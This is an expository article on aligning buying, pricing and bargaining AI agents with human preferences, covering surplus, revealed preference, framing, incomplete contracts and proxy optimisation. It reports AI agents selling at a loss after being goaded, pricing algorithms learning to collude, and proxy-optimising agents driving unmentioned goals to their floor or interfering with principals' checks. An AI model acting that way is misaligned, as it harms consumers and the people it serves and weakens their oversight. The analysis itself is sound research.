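# Aligning AI agents in economic environments with human preferences: design problems and the role of welfare metrics

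## AI agents that buy, sell and bargain for people

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own rather than only answering questions. In an economic environment, such as a shop, a marketplace, an auction or a simulation of one, these actions are offers, purchases, prices and allocations. The agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the kind of agent that developers have been working towards. It takes a general instruction, such as to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, forms its own plan, and makes whatever transactions the plan requires.

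Aligning such an agent with human preferences means getting it to pursue what people want, where "people" may mean only the person it acts for or everyone its trades affect. A welfare metric is any number that represents how well a group of people is doing. Economists have long used such metrics to judge trades, and designers of AI agents have adopted them, both to score agents and to give them an objective to maximise. Economists and philosophers disagree about which measure captures welfare itself, meaning how well a person's life goes.

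These agents do different jobs. A shopping agent works for a buyer. In a benchmark that the card company Visa (2026) published in November, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but doesn't state a budget or most of the other requirements. The agent has to find these out in conversation, then buy a television that meets them, or nothing if none does. A pricing agent works for a seller. Some German petrol stations, for example, have let algorithms set their pump prices since 2017. A bargaining agent negotiates with the other party, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded employees' belongings after short interviews about what each person wanted and at what price. A planner has no customer and instead sets income-tax rates in a simulated economy. Simulated workers respond by working more or less, and the planner adjusts the rates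 to raise a score that its designer has chosen for the population as a whole.

Consumers had only begun to let AI agents shop for them by the end of 2026. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday that year, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders from AI agents, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025, so the agents' share was roughly one dollar in two thousand. Orders from agents are growing fast, however. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders at merchants that use the company's fraud-prevention service, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, though the multiple is that large mostly because the 2025 figure was close to zero. Forter counts only orders that an agent completes, from finding the product to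 paying for it.

Payment tools for AI agents are becoming available before most consumers trust AI to use them. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). In a survey Visa released in September, 72% of American consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. Sellers are further along in using automation. Algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, so a person shopping without an agent may well be dealing with software.

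Responsibility for an AI agent's actions is only partly settled. In August 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had kept Perplexity's Comet, a browser that can make purchases for its user, off Amazon's site. The court reasoned that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, because the agent acts only when its user tells it to. The underlying case continues (Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*). It is also still unclear who bears the loss when an agent makes a rogue purchase (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*).

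### One laptop, two buyers

A seller has one laptop and will sell it for $200 or more. Ben would pay up to $400 for it. Ana, who is poorer, would pay up to $360. The price is $240.

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters. If all of Ben's numbers are doubled, they still represent the same preferences, and a 7 for Ben can't be meaningfully compared with a 5 for Ana.

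Willingness to pay turns this into money. It is the most that a person would give up for a thing, which for Ben is the amount w that leaves him indifferent between buying and not buying:

U(laptop, m − w) = U(no laptop, m)

The formula includes m, the money he starts with, so willingness to pay depends on how much money a person has as well as how much they want the thing. Ana's $360 may be lower than Ben's $400 only because it is harder for her to spare the money.

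A buyer's surplus is the most they would pay minus the price. A seller's surplus is the price minus their cost, which here is $200, the least the seller would accept for the laptop. Total surplus is the sum of all buyers' and sellers' surpluses.

| Outcome | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to Ben at $240 | $160 | $40 | $200 |
| Sale to Ana at $240 | $120 | $40 | $160 |
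| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Total surplus depends on who ends up with the laptop, and the price only divides it between buyer and seller. If Ben buys the laptop at price p, his surplus is 400 − p and the seller's is p − 200, which add up to 200 at any price. At $390, for example, Ben would keep $10 and the seller $190.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Leaving the laptop unsold is inefficient, since selling it to either buyer at $240 would benefit the seller and that buyer and leave the other buyer no worse off. Whether the sale to Ana is efficient depends on what can happen afterwards. If she has to keep the laptop and no more money can change hands, the sale is efficient, because moving the laptop to Ben would take away her $120 gain. The sale is inefficient if she can resell the laptop and would accept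 the same $360 she was willing to pay for it. Reselling it to Ben at $380 would then make each of them $20 better off and raise total surplus from $160 to the full $200.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine AI assistants routinely making side deals. In their example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can then spend on something its own user cares about more. The payment makes the deal better for both users, because without it one of them would lose the room and get nothing in return.

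Where no such payment is possible, Pareto efficiency does not rank the sale to Ben against the sale to Ana. Total surplus ranks the sale to Ben $40 higher, but it does so by adding Ana's dollars to Ben's as if a dollar were worth the same to both.

### Three questions about an agent

Suppose Ben sends an AI agent to buy the laptop. Asking whether the agent is "aligned" combines three questions that need separate answers: whether it knows what Ben wants, whether it acts on that, and whether the result is good for everyone affected.

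An agent may be entirely loyal and still not know enough about what its user wants. If Ben's agent believes that his limit is $220, it will try to save him money by walking away from a price of $240, and cost him $160. Hadfield and Koh give a reason to expect such gaps in knowledge to be normal. A person cannot spell out in advance what he would choose from a very large range of options, for much the same reason that two firms cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. Visa's results are consistent with this. Across 22 models and 15 shopping tasks, 57.2% of runs passed. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of the time, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Visa fails any run in which the model has not found out enough to justify its decision, even if the product happens to suit.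 But there is similar evidence from Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on behalf of employees. The trading itself went well, and the market fell short mostly for lack of information about the people.

An agent can also fail its user when it has all the information it needs. Ben's agent may be given his $400 limit and still reveal it to the seller, who then asks $390. Or its developer may take a commission from the seller. A real case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an AI model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The failure was in how the model acted, since it is obvious that a shop owner would rather not sell below cost. More generally, Hadfield and Koh point out that a developer can train an agent to optimise for a goal and still not be sure what the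 finished agent is optimising. AI researchers call this the alignment problem.

The principal may find this hard to notice. Someone who searches a shop's website can see the sponsored listings and scroll past them, but someone who sends an agent gets back a short list without seeing what the agent dropped. Manchon observes that they also can't tell whether the ranking reflects quality or a seller's payment. Optimistic accounts of agents often leave this out. Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, expects agents to reward better products, since each buyer will in effect have researched every purchase for hours. Cowen (2026) quotes this argument in *The economics of agents*, including Collison's admission that much of it assumes agents are on the consumer's side.

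Even when an agent understands its user and serves them loyally, that does not settle whether the outcome is good for everybody. Suppose Ana also has an agent, which reaches the seller first and buys at $240. It has understood Ana and served her well, but total surplus is $160 when it could have been $200, and Ben gets nothing. The result is worse by total surplus, but someone who gives weight to the fact that Ana is poorer might well disagree, and no further fact about her agent will resolve the disagreement.

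Hadfield and Koh report that independent algorithms in repeated pricing games have learned to hold prices above the competitive level, and they cite the German petrol market as evidence from outside the laboratory. Each algorithm may be doing exactly what its own firm wants, while customers pay more. Cowen expects suppliers' agents to attempt collusion, possibly without the suppliers intending it, and thinks the law may have no simple way to stop them. He also expects such collusion to break down occasionally, so that prices drift upwards and then drop suddenly.

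Ignorance among many agents can spill over in a similar way. Under the first welfare theorem, competitive trading among self-interested people leads to a Pareto efficient outcome in idealised conditions. This result depends on market choices expressing what those people want. Hadfield and Koh argue that if agents err independently and in no particular direction, and each buyer is small, the errors cancel out in market prices, though they still harm the individual buyers. If a great many agents favour the same marketplace, or the same third party manipulates them, prices no longer reflect what people want, which also affects buyers whose own agents made no mistake.

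### Where the numbers come from

The laptop example assumes that Ben would pay $400 and Ana $360. In practice, someone has to obtain these figures, and how strongly a total of $200 counts as evidence depends on where they come from.

In a simulation, the designer writes the preferences. If Ben and Ana are programs with 400 and 360 in their code, a total surplus of $200 is exactly right by construction, and the only doubt is whether any real buyer resembles them. Visa's benchmark is also a simulation, although its subject is everyday shopping. Roberts explains that its customers were AI agents, each with an assigned list of needs, such as a television that works with a child's games console, has a 30-day return window and supports a particular picture format. The customer volunteered some of these needs and withheld the rest. Every run therefore has a definite right answer, which real shopping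 seldom offers, and the pass rate of 57.2% measures success at satisfying Visa's lists. A real customer may not have a complete list, and may change her mind when she sees the prices.

In a laboratory, experimenters induce values by paying for them. The experimenter promises to pay one buyer $400 for a token and another buyer $360, and charges the seller $200 for supplying it. If the first buyer gets the token for $240, he earns $160. The experimenter therefore knows the surplus to the dollar, and unlike in a simulation, the participants are real people who can lose their tempers or misread the rules. The method works only if they want the cash more than anything else the session offers. A participant who would rather punish a greedy seller than earn $160 is acting on a preference that the experimenter did not assign. When testing an AI agent, an experimenter who gives the agent its principal's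 value can also measure only how well it bargains, not whether it could have found out what the principal wanted.

In a real market, an observer has to infer the values, usually from what people choose. Economists call this method revealed preference. If Ben buys at $240, an observer learns only that he would pay at least that much, so his surplus is zero or more. The observer can't tell that it is actually $160. Seeing purchases at different prices gives more information. Manchon recounts that in December 2025, volunteers ordering from one Washington supermarket through the grocery service Instacart found the same dozen eggs at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, in what Instacart described as randomised tests. A seller who runs such tests can see what share of shoppers buys at each price and so estimate willingness to pay across the group, but not for any one shopper.

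All of this assumes that the person made the choice. When an agent does the buying, a sale is evidence of what the agent chose, and it is evidence of what the principal wanted only if the agent knew the principal's wishes and acted on them. In Visa's test, 54% of the failed runs, or about 23 of every 100 runs overall, still ended in a purchase. Some of those customers may have got a suitable product by luck. For the others, a sales record would list a willing buyer at the price paid, and a surplus estimate based on that record would count the mistake as a gain.

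## Which of a person's preferences an agent should serve

Ben's card is automatically charged $40 a month for a gym he hasn't visited in eleven months. He now hands his bills over to an AI agent and tells it to keep his subscriptions paid. Whether the agent should make the next gym payment depends on which of his preferences it is supposed to serve.

Suppose a man has told his agent to pay his subscriptions, and one of them is a gym membership that has renewed eleven times and cost him $440 without a single visit. An agent that serves his instruction pays. An agent that serves the preference revealed by his past choices also pays, because he let the membership renew when he could have stopped it. An agent that serves the preference he would hold on informed reflection has to work out what he would decide if he considered the money spent, the lack of visits, and a realistic forecast of how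 often he will go. He would probably cancel. An agent that serves his welfare might keep the membership and start booking him into classes, because exercise would do him good.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws these distinctions and adds two more targets, the intention behind an instruction and the moral values of a person or society. Instructions fail when an agent follows them too literally. Ben was probably thinking of the electricity and the phone, and may have had no intention about the gym. Nobody can observe an informed preference, so the agent has to correct the preferences it observes, and somebody has to choose the correction. Gabriel also points out that a fully informed person may still want to harm themselves or others. Gabriel thinks people broadly agree on the core elements of welfare, such as health, security and relationships, but the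 same list includes autonomy, which unrequested gym classes would reduce.

### What past choices reveal

Economists have mostly worked with revealed preference. A person reveals a preference for x over y by choosing x when y was also available. To derive a utility function from such choices, economists assume that the person can rank any two options, that someone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z, and that the ranking doesn't depend on the circumstances of the choice. For choices between gambles, they also assume that people maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability.

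People break these assumptions in regular ways. Suppose someone takes $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $45. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, then

U(30) > 0.8 × U(45), and dividing both sides by four, 0.25 × U(30) > 0.2 × U(45).

So the same person should prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Many people who take the sure $30 choose the 20% chance of $45 instead, and no utility function fits both choices.

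Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent does better with a person's imperfect choices or with written instructions. In their experiment, 267 people chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs and wrote a prompt telling an agent how to choose for them. They then chose from 13 new pairs. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the prompt, and two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy. The gap is small, and the prompt worked better for about a quarter of participants. When participants had to pick which agent would act for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance. The test also treats people's later choices as correct, so an agent that repeats someone's mistake is counted as right.

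Developers who infer preferences from behaviour usually allow for mistakes by treating them as random noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they become perfect.

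The formula works badly for Ben. Suppose the membership is worth nothing to him, and he picks an option worth $10 more about 73% of the time (β = 0.1 per dollar). The chance that he would renew in any one month is then 1/(1 + e⁴), just under 2%, and the chance that he would renew eleven times in a row is less than one in a billion billion. Software built on this model will therefore estimate that he values the membership at around $40 or more. It can't represent the likelier explanation, that he never thinks about the membership.

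Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found evidence that this kind of inertia is common. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer has to actively renew a subscription or lose it. In payment records for ten subscription services, cancellation rates were much higher in the months when cards were replaced. They estimate that inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenues on average, for a given set of initial subscribers. An agent that treated renewal as a preference would continue those payments, and if it also updated the card details, it would remove the one occasion when Ben might have decided whether to keep the subscription.

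### When the choice depends on the framing

Behavioural welfare economics tries to say what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent in this way. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the guide to welfare but demand more of it. They separate the options a person has, X, from what they call the ancillary condition, d. This is any feature of the situation that may sway the choice but shouldn't matter to someone judging the result, such as which option is the default or what order the options come in. C(X, d) is whatever the person is willing to choose from X under d. Option x is then unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

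y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y if the person never picks y when they could have had x. Ben keeps the membership when it renews automatically, but would drop it if he had to decide whether to renew after getting a new card. Neither keeping nor dropping the membership is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

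The criterion only partly settles other cases. Suppose Ben would pay $400 for a laptop if the shop displays a crossed-out price of $600, and $340 if it doesn't. At $240 he buys either way, so buying is unambiguously better for him, and his surplus is between $100 and $160. At $370 he buys only when he sees the crossed-out price, so the criterion doesn't rank buying against not buying. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their version of surplus converges on the standard figure as the influence of framing shrinks.

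The ranking has gaps, but it can't be circular. Suppose someone unambiguously chose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. They would never take coffee when tea was available, juice when coffee was, or tea when juice was, so they couldn't choose any of the three if offered them all. Since people do choose something, no such circle exists. If an agent only moves Ben to options he unambiguously chooses over his current one, it will therefore never lead him back to where he started.

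Bernheim and Rangel accept gaps in the ranking so that their criterion never overrules a choice. If a person would pick an option under at least one condition that counts, no other option in the same set qualifies as an improvement. They prove that any other criterion with this property leaves at least as much unranked. The gaps matter more for a shopping agent than for an economist, because the agent often sets the ancillary condition itself. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when only one other flavour is on offer, whichever it is, but walks away from a display of thirty. An agent that chooses how many jams to show this shopper therefore has a large influence on whether the shopper buys one.

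Some gaps close if certain choices are excluded. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misperceived the options, and they would accept outside evidence of this, such as a simple test of what the person knew. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. If Ben never noticed the charge, his renewals are excluded and cancelling ranks above renewing. But he may have noticed it and put off a tedious phone call. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the subscription study, Strulov-Shlain stresses that the remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If Ben put off the call, he made no mistake about his options, and an agent can help just by making the call once he agrees.

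Evidence about attention won't settle every conflict. On Sunday, Ben may want to exercise on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he may want to stay at home. One could favor his Sunday choice because it is free of temptation, or his Tuesday choice because he doesn't appreciate the burden of exercise until then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't decide between these views. Asking Ben which choice should govern only produces another choice, which he also has to make at a particular time.

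### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better data about choices would not address the main problem. They call the dominant approach to AI alignment "preferentist" and divide it into four theses, of which most methods assume at least two.

The descriptive thesis is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are systematic, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and represent the separate values that people weigh before they form a preference.

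Preferentists also hold that a rational agent, human or artificial, maximises expected utility. The usual defence is that anyone who doesn't can be exploited. For example, someone might be unable to rank a house against a flat, but prefer the flat with a parking space to the flat without one. They might swap the flat with parking for the house, then the house for the flat without parking, and end up worse off by their own standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can leave options unranked and still avoid this loss if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. They add that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences are worth having. They propose tools whose preferences are complete only within a given task, and systems that can reason about norms.

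For an agent with a single principal, the preferentist goal is to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. But there may be no single set of preferences to satisfy. Preferences differ between contexts and change over a lifetime, and later ones aren't always better informed. They also form partly through dealings with the AI, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) emphasises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align the agent with the norms of its role. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what the person wants. It helps them make hard choices for themselves with better information, respects the values behind their requests, and won't harm others on their behalf. Preferences still serve as evidence of what the person values.

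The last thesis extends preference satisfaction to many people by adding their preferences together. The objections are that the preferences people report may not reflect their welfare, that there may be no way to compare one person's with another's, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate its norms.

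They make an exception for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, which cover much of what economic agents do. In these tasks, people willingly trade quality against cost, and a utility function may represent their preferences well enough. Ben's laptop is one such case. Problems start when an assistant manages his affairs over months or years.

Even there, the two approaches may recommend the same thing. A good assistant would tell Ben that he hasn't used the gym for eleven months and ask whether to keep paying, and a well-designed preferentist agent might do the same. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the principles of such a design: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from behaviour. An uncertain agent has good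 reason to ask when a question takes a few seconds and a mistake costs $40.

Suppose Ben then answers that he knows all this and wants to keep the membership. The best argument for serving preferences is that the agent should then keep it, because the money is his and running his own life is part of what makes it go well. An agent that may override him for his own good needs a theory of his good, and that theory will come from a developer who may be earning a commission from the gym. Ben can check whether the agent did what he asked, but he would find it much harder to check a claim that it acted in his true interest. Role norms carry some of this risk too, because an assistant that puts a person's values above their requests has to decide what those values are.

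Evidence that people choose inconsistently is a weaker reason to override their choices than it may seem. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) illustrates this with a well-known framing experiment, in which the wording of a question about a disease changed which of two programmes people chose. Both programmes had the same expected result, 200 people saved and 400 dead, so either choice was equally good for someone indifferent to risk. The experiment didn't establish whether the change in wording left anyone worse off.

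Deference to a person's preferences has limits. Bernheim and Rangel allow paternalism where nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have been deprived may come to want little. An agent that serves only the wants they express would help to keep them deprived.

### An experiment on giving up control

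Researchers can partly measure how much people want to decide for themselves and what they lose by doing so. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in 81 groups of three. The experimenters induced each player's private values for the chips by paying a bonus based on the surplus earned. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade.

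Each group played three games, in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change before sending. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't edit or veto it. The same language model powered all three, and players decided each turn whether to use it. In simulation, groups made up entirely of these agents had captured 59.5% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier experiment. The instructions didn't tell players that the AI was better.

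| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for a future game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| How often players used the AI to make offers | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Change in group surplus against people without AI (percentage points of the maximum) | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint surplus per accepted trade, offer made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint surplus per accepted trade, offer made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

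The remaining 21.4% of players wanted no AI at all, slightly more than wanted the Delegate. Yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised group surplus, and that result is fragile. Its p-value is 0.033 alone but 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The comparison group also came from the earlier experiment, so the players without AI weren't drawn at random from the same pool.

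Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. People tend to propose small, even swaps, which feel fair but forgo possible gains. With the Advisor, players rewrote 29.4% of the offers they had asked for, and more often made the trade smaller than larger. With the Coach, only 30.5% changed their offer after feedback. The Delegate's offers went to the other players unchanged. The AI also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, so Advisor and Coach users had less time to consider its suggestions.

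The figures for individual trades only partly fit this account. Accepted offers made with the Advisor, even after players had edited them, were worth almost as much as the Delegate's. Multiplying the number of trades by their average surplus shows that nearly nine-tenths of the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor came from offers made without any AI. Editing can't explain that, and neither can ignoring the AI, since players used the Delegate less often than the Advisor.

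Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bolder offers improved the market for everyone. Players in Delegate games who never used it to make an offer earned 21.6% more than players in the human-only groups, and slightly more than those who did. If that is a true spillover, the agents weren't exploiting unassisted people. But the result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and players chose whether to delegate, so good bargainers may have preferred to make their own offers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that unassisted players in Advisor games, who faced AI-made offers of similar quality, had no such gain. Players also weren't told when others used AI, and might have bargained more warily had they known.

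### Is the wish for control a mistake?

The players who preferred the Advisor may have been wrong about what was good for them. Zhu and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier research on algorithm aversion, which found that people reject algorithms after seeing them err but accept them more readily if they can adjust the output. The players also didn't know how well the AI performed. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, a choice made without understanding the options' consequences is a poor guide to welfare.

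The other reading is that players valued control. Induced values leave out the wish to make one's own decisions, just as they leave out the wish to punish a greedy seller. Bonuses averaged $4.50, and the study's estimates put the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor at roughly 60 cents per player per game. A player could rationally give that up to play their own game. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which restricting people's choices made a task feel less meaningful even when they performed better. Players may also have had a reason to make small, even swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these swaps signal trustworthiness, which is useful in a long relationship but hardly at all in a short game between strangers.

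The players' explanations can help distinguish a mistake from a preference. One who wanted no AI wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own," a belief that the results could disprove. One who chose the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control," which evidence about earnings wouldn't refute. An experimenter could show players what they earned under each kind of help and then let them pay to keep control. A player who still paid would be expressing an informed preference, and a measure of welfare that left it out would be incomplete. Zhu and colleagues didn't run this test. Players gave up no money by stating a preference in the survey, and in actual play the Advisor's lead over the Delegate was only about six percentage points.

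One proposed compromise is for the agent to prepare a trade and send it unless the user objects within a set time. This would give the user back some control, though a user who felt obliged to check every trade would save little effort. It also leaves open who bears the loss when users keep control. If delegating improves the offers that other players receive, those players lose something when a user refuses to delegate, and the 60 cents that a player is willing to give up doesn't cover that loss.

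## What the agent is not told

Suppose Ben tells an agent to buy him a laptop for no more than $400. He doesn't mention that he needs a French keyboard or that he wouldn't want a stolen laptop. Even if he added both points, he would still have left out fan noise, warranty length and what to do if the shop offers a refurbished model.

Lawyers and economists know the same problem from contracts. A complete contract would set out what each side must do, and what it gets in return, in every situation that could arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people rarely write one. Nobody can foresee every situation, and trying takes time and money. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate.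 Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions that both sides would take for granted, such as excusing the farmer if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas are rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers are in the same position when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions during training. Designers overlook side effects, run out of time, and don't know how to build a reward for some things they care about. Misspecified rewards are therefore routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract with a language model would need the right score for every possible answer to every possible prompt, and there are too many combinations to list.

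People can work under incomplete contracts because they share many expectations that the contracts leave out. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations, such as the one to avoid the vase, implied terms. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it carries has no incentive to avoid the vase.

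Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the implied terms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather build agents that can work out what the surrounding community would say about a new case, as the worker does. Language models have probably made some progress towards this since 2018, because they learn from a vast amount of writing about how people treat each other. Ben's agent probably won't need to be told about stolen goods, but it can't learn that Ben types in French from what it knows about other people.

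Training an agent harder on the part of its job that the designer can measure may widen the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a well-known result that when only some of an employee's tasks can be measured, it can be better to weaken or drop the reward for those tasks. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that sound cars need repairing. The same result may apply to shopping agents, since a developer can easily measure how much money an agent saved but not how well the product suits the customer.

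### Optimising an incomplete brief

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically when this happens to an agent with an incomplete goal and how bad the result can be.

Suppose Ana has $100 to spend on her bicycle. She can put it into comfort, such as a softer saddle, or into safety, such as brakes and lights. If c and s are the dollars spent on each, her true utility is

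U = √c + √s, where c + s = 100.

A user plans to spend $36 on comfort and $64 on safety, and asks an agent to improve the plan. She mentions only comfort in her instructions, so the agent uses comfort as its proxy, the measurable objective that stands in for what she wants. The agent moves money from safety to comfort, one dollar at a time.

| Comfort (the proxy) | Safety | True utility |
|---|---|---|
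| $36 | $64 | 14 |
| $50 | $50 | 14.14 |
| $64 | $36 | 14 |
| $100 | $0 | 10 |

Ana benefits at first, because an extra dollar does more for comfort than for safety. Past $50, an extra dollar does more for safety, and past $64 she is worse off than if she had never used the agent. The proxy rises throughout. If she had first tried the agent with a few dollars, she would have concluded that her brief was good.

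Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model generalises this example. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U increases in each of them. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is now the list of all the attributes. C also increases in each attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it can't fall. The agent's proxy includes fewer than L of the attributes and increases in each one it includes. All three functions are continuous.

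Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

This isn't always a disaster. Ana's utility falls from 14 to 10 and stops there, because she can't spend less than nothing on safety. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. The set of states

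{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact (closed and bounded) for every number u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every incomplete proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute k, there is some level B such that, if bₖ is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

Compactness here means, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u, typically because of diminishing returns. But an incomplete proxy causes unlimited harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose Ana's utility were ln c + ln s, so that each halving of safety lowered it by the same amount. Her utility would start at 7.74, reach zero when about one cent was left for safety, and fall without limit as the agent took the rest of that cent.

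Law and custom can also complete a brief by setting floors. If the law requires brakes and lights that cost $40, the agent has to stop at $60 for comfort and $40 for safety. Ana's utility is then 14.07, slightly higher than at the start, even though the agent has pursued an incomplete goal as far as it could.

The theorems describe an agent that can keep optimising indefinitely over a continuous range of options. An agent choosing from twenty laptops on a web page can go no further than the highest-scoring one, and in a real shop the better brands may be both more comfortable to use and safer. The model fits better where an agent can change the available options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Optimising a proxy that includes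 any two of these eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

### Two remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an agent that has to leave the omitted attributes as they are. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. For Ana, however, this means keeping $64 for safety. The agent could help her only if some of her $100 were unspent, and she has already allocated all of it. It is also hard to build an agent that leaves a large number of unlisted things unchanged.

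The other remedy is to update the proxy. The principal looks at the results at regular intervals, then stops the agent, lets it continue or gives it a new proxy. At each check, she should include in the proxy the attributes where another unit of resources would add most to her utility. If Ana checks each time the agent has moved $10, she sees comfort go from $36 to $46 to $56. Another dollar would then add more to her utility if spent on safety, so she changes the proxy to safety. As long as she keeps switching like this, her utility stays above 14.1. If she checks only after the agent has moved $40, the first plan she sees has $76 for comfort and $24 for safety, and her utility has already fallen to 13.62.

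The guarantee of improvement therefore holds only if the agent moves slowly relative to how often it is checked, wastes nothing, and doesn't interfere with the checks. An agent that might give up a lot of safety for a tiny gain in comfort could do unlimited damage before the first check, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Ana must also notice how much safety she has lost and know how much she minds, even though she forgot to mention safety. Updating helps because people often recognise problems they wouldn't have thought of in advance.

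Combining the remedies works better still in the model. If the principal includes the attributes she is most and least sensitive to at each check, and the agent holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible outcome. But she then has to know how she would rank all the attributes, including those she has left out so far.

### What Project Swap measured

The theorems assume that the agent's brief is incomplete. Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured how much is missing after a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with the AI model Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. A Claude agent then negotiated with other people's agents on an open trading floor, aiming to swap each person's book for a summer read they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books by interest,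 and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books.

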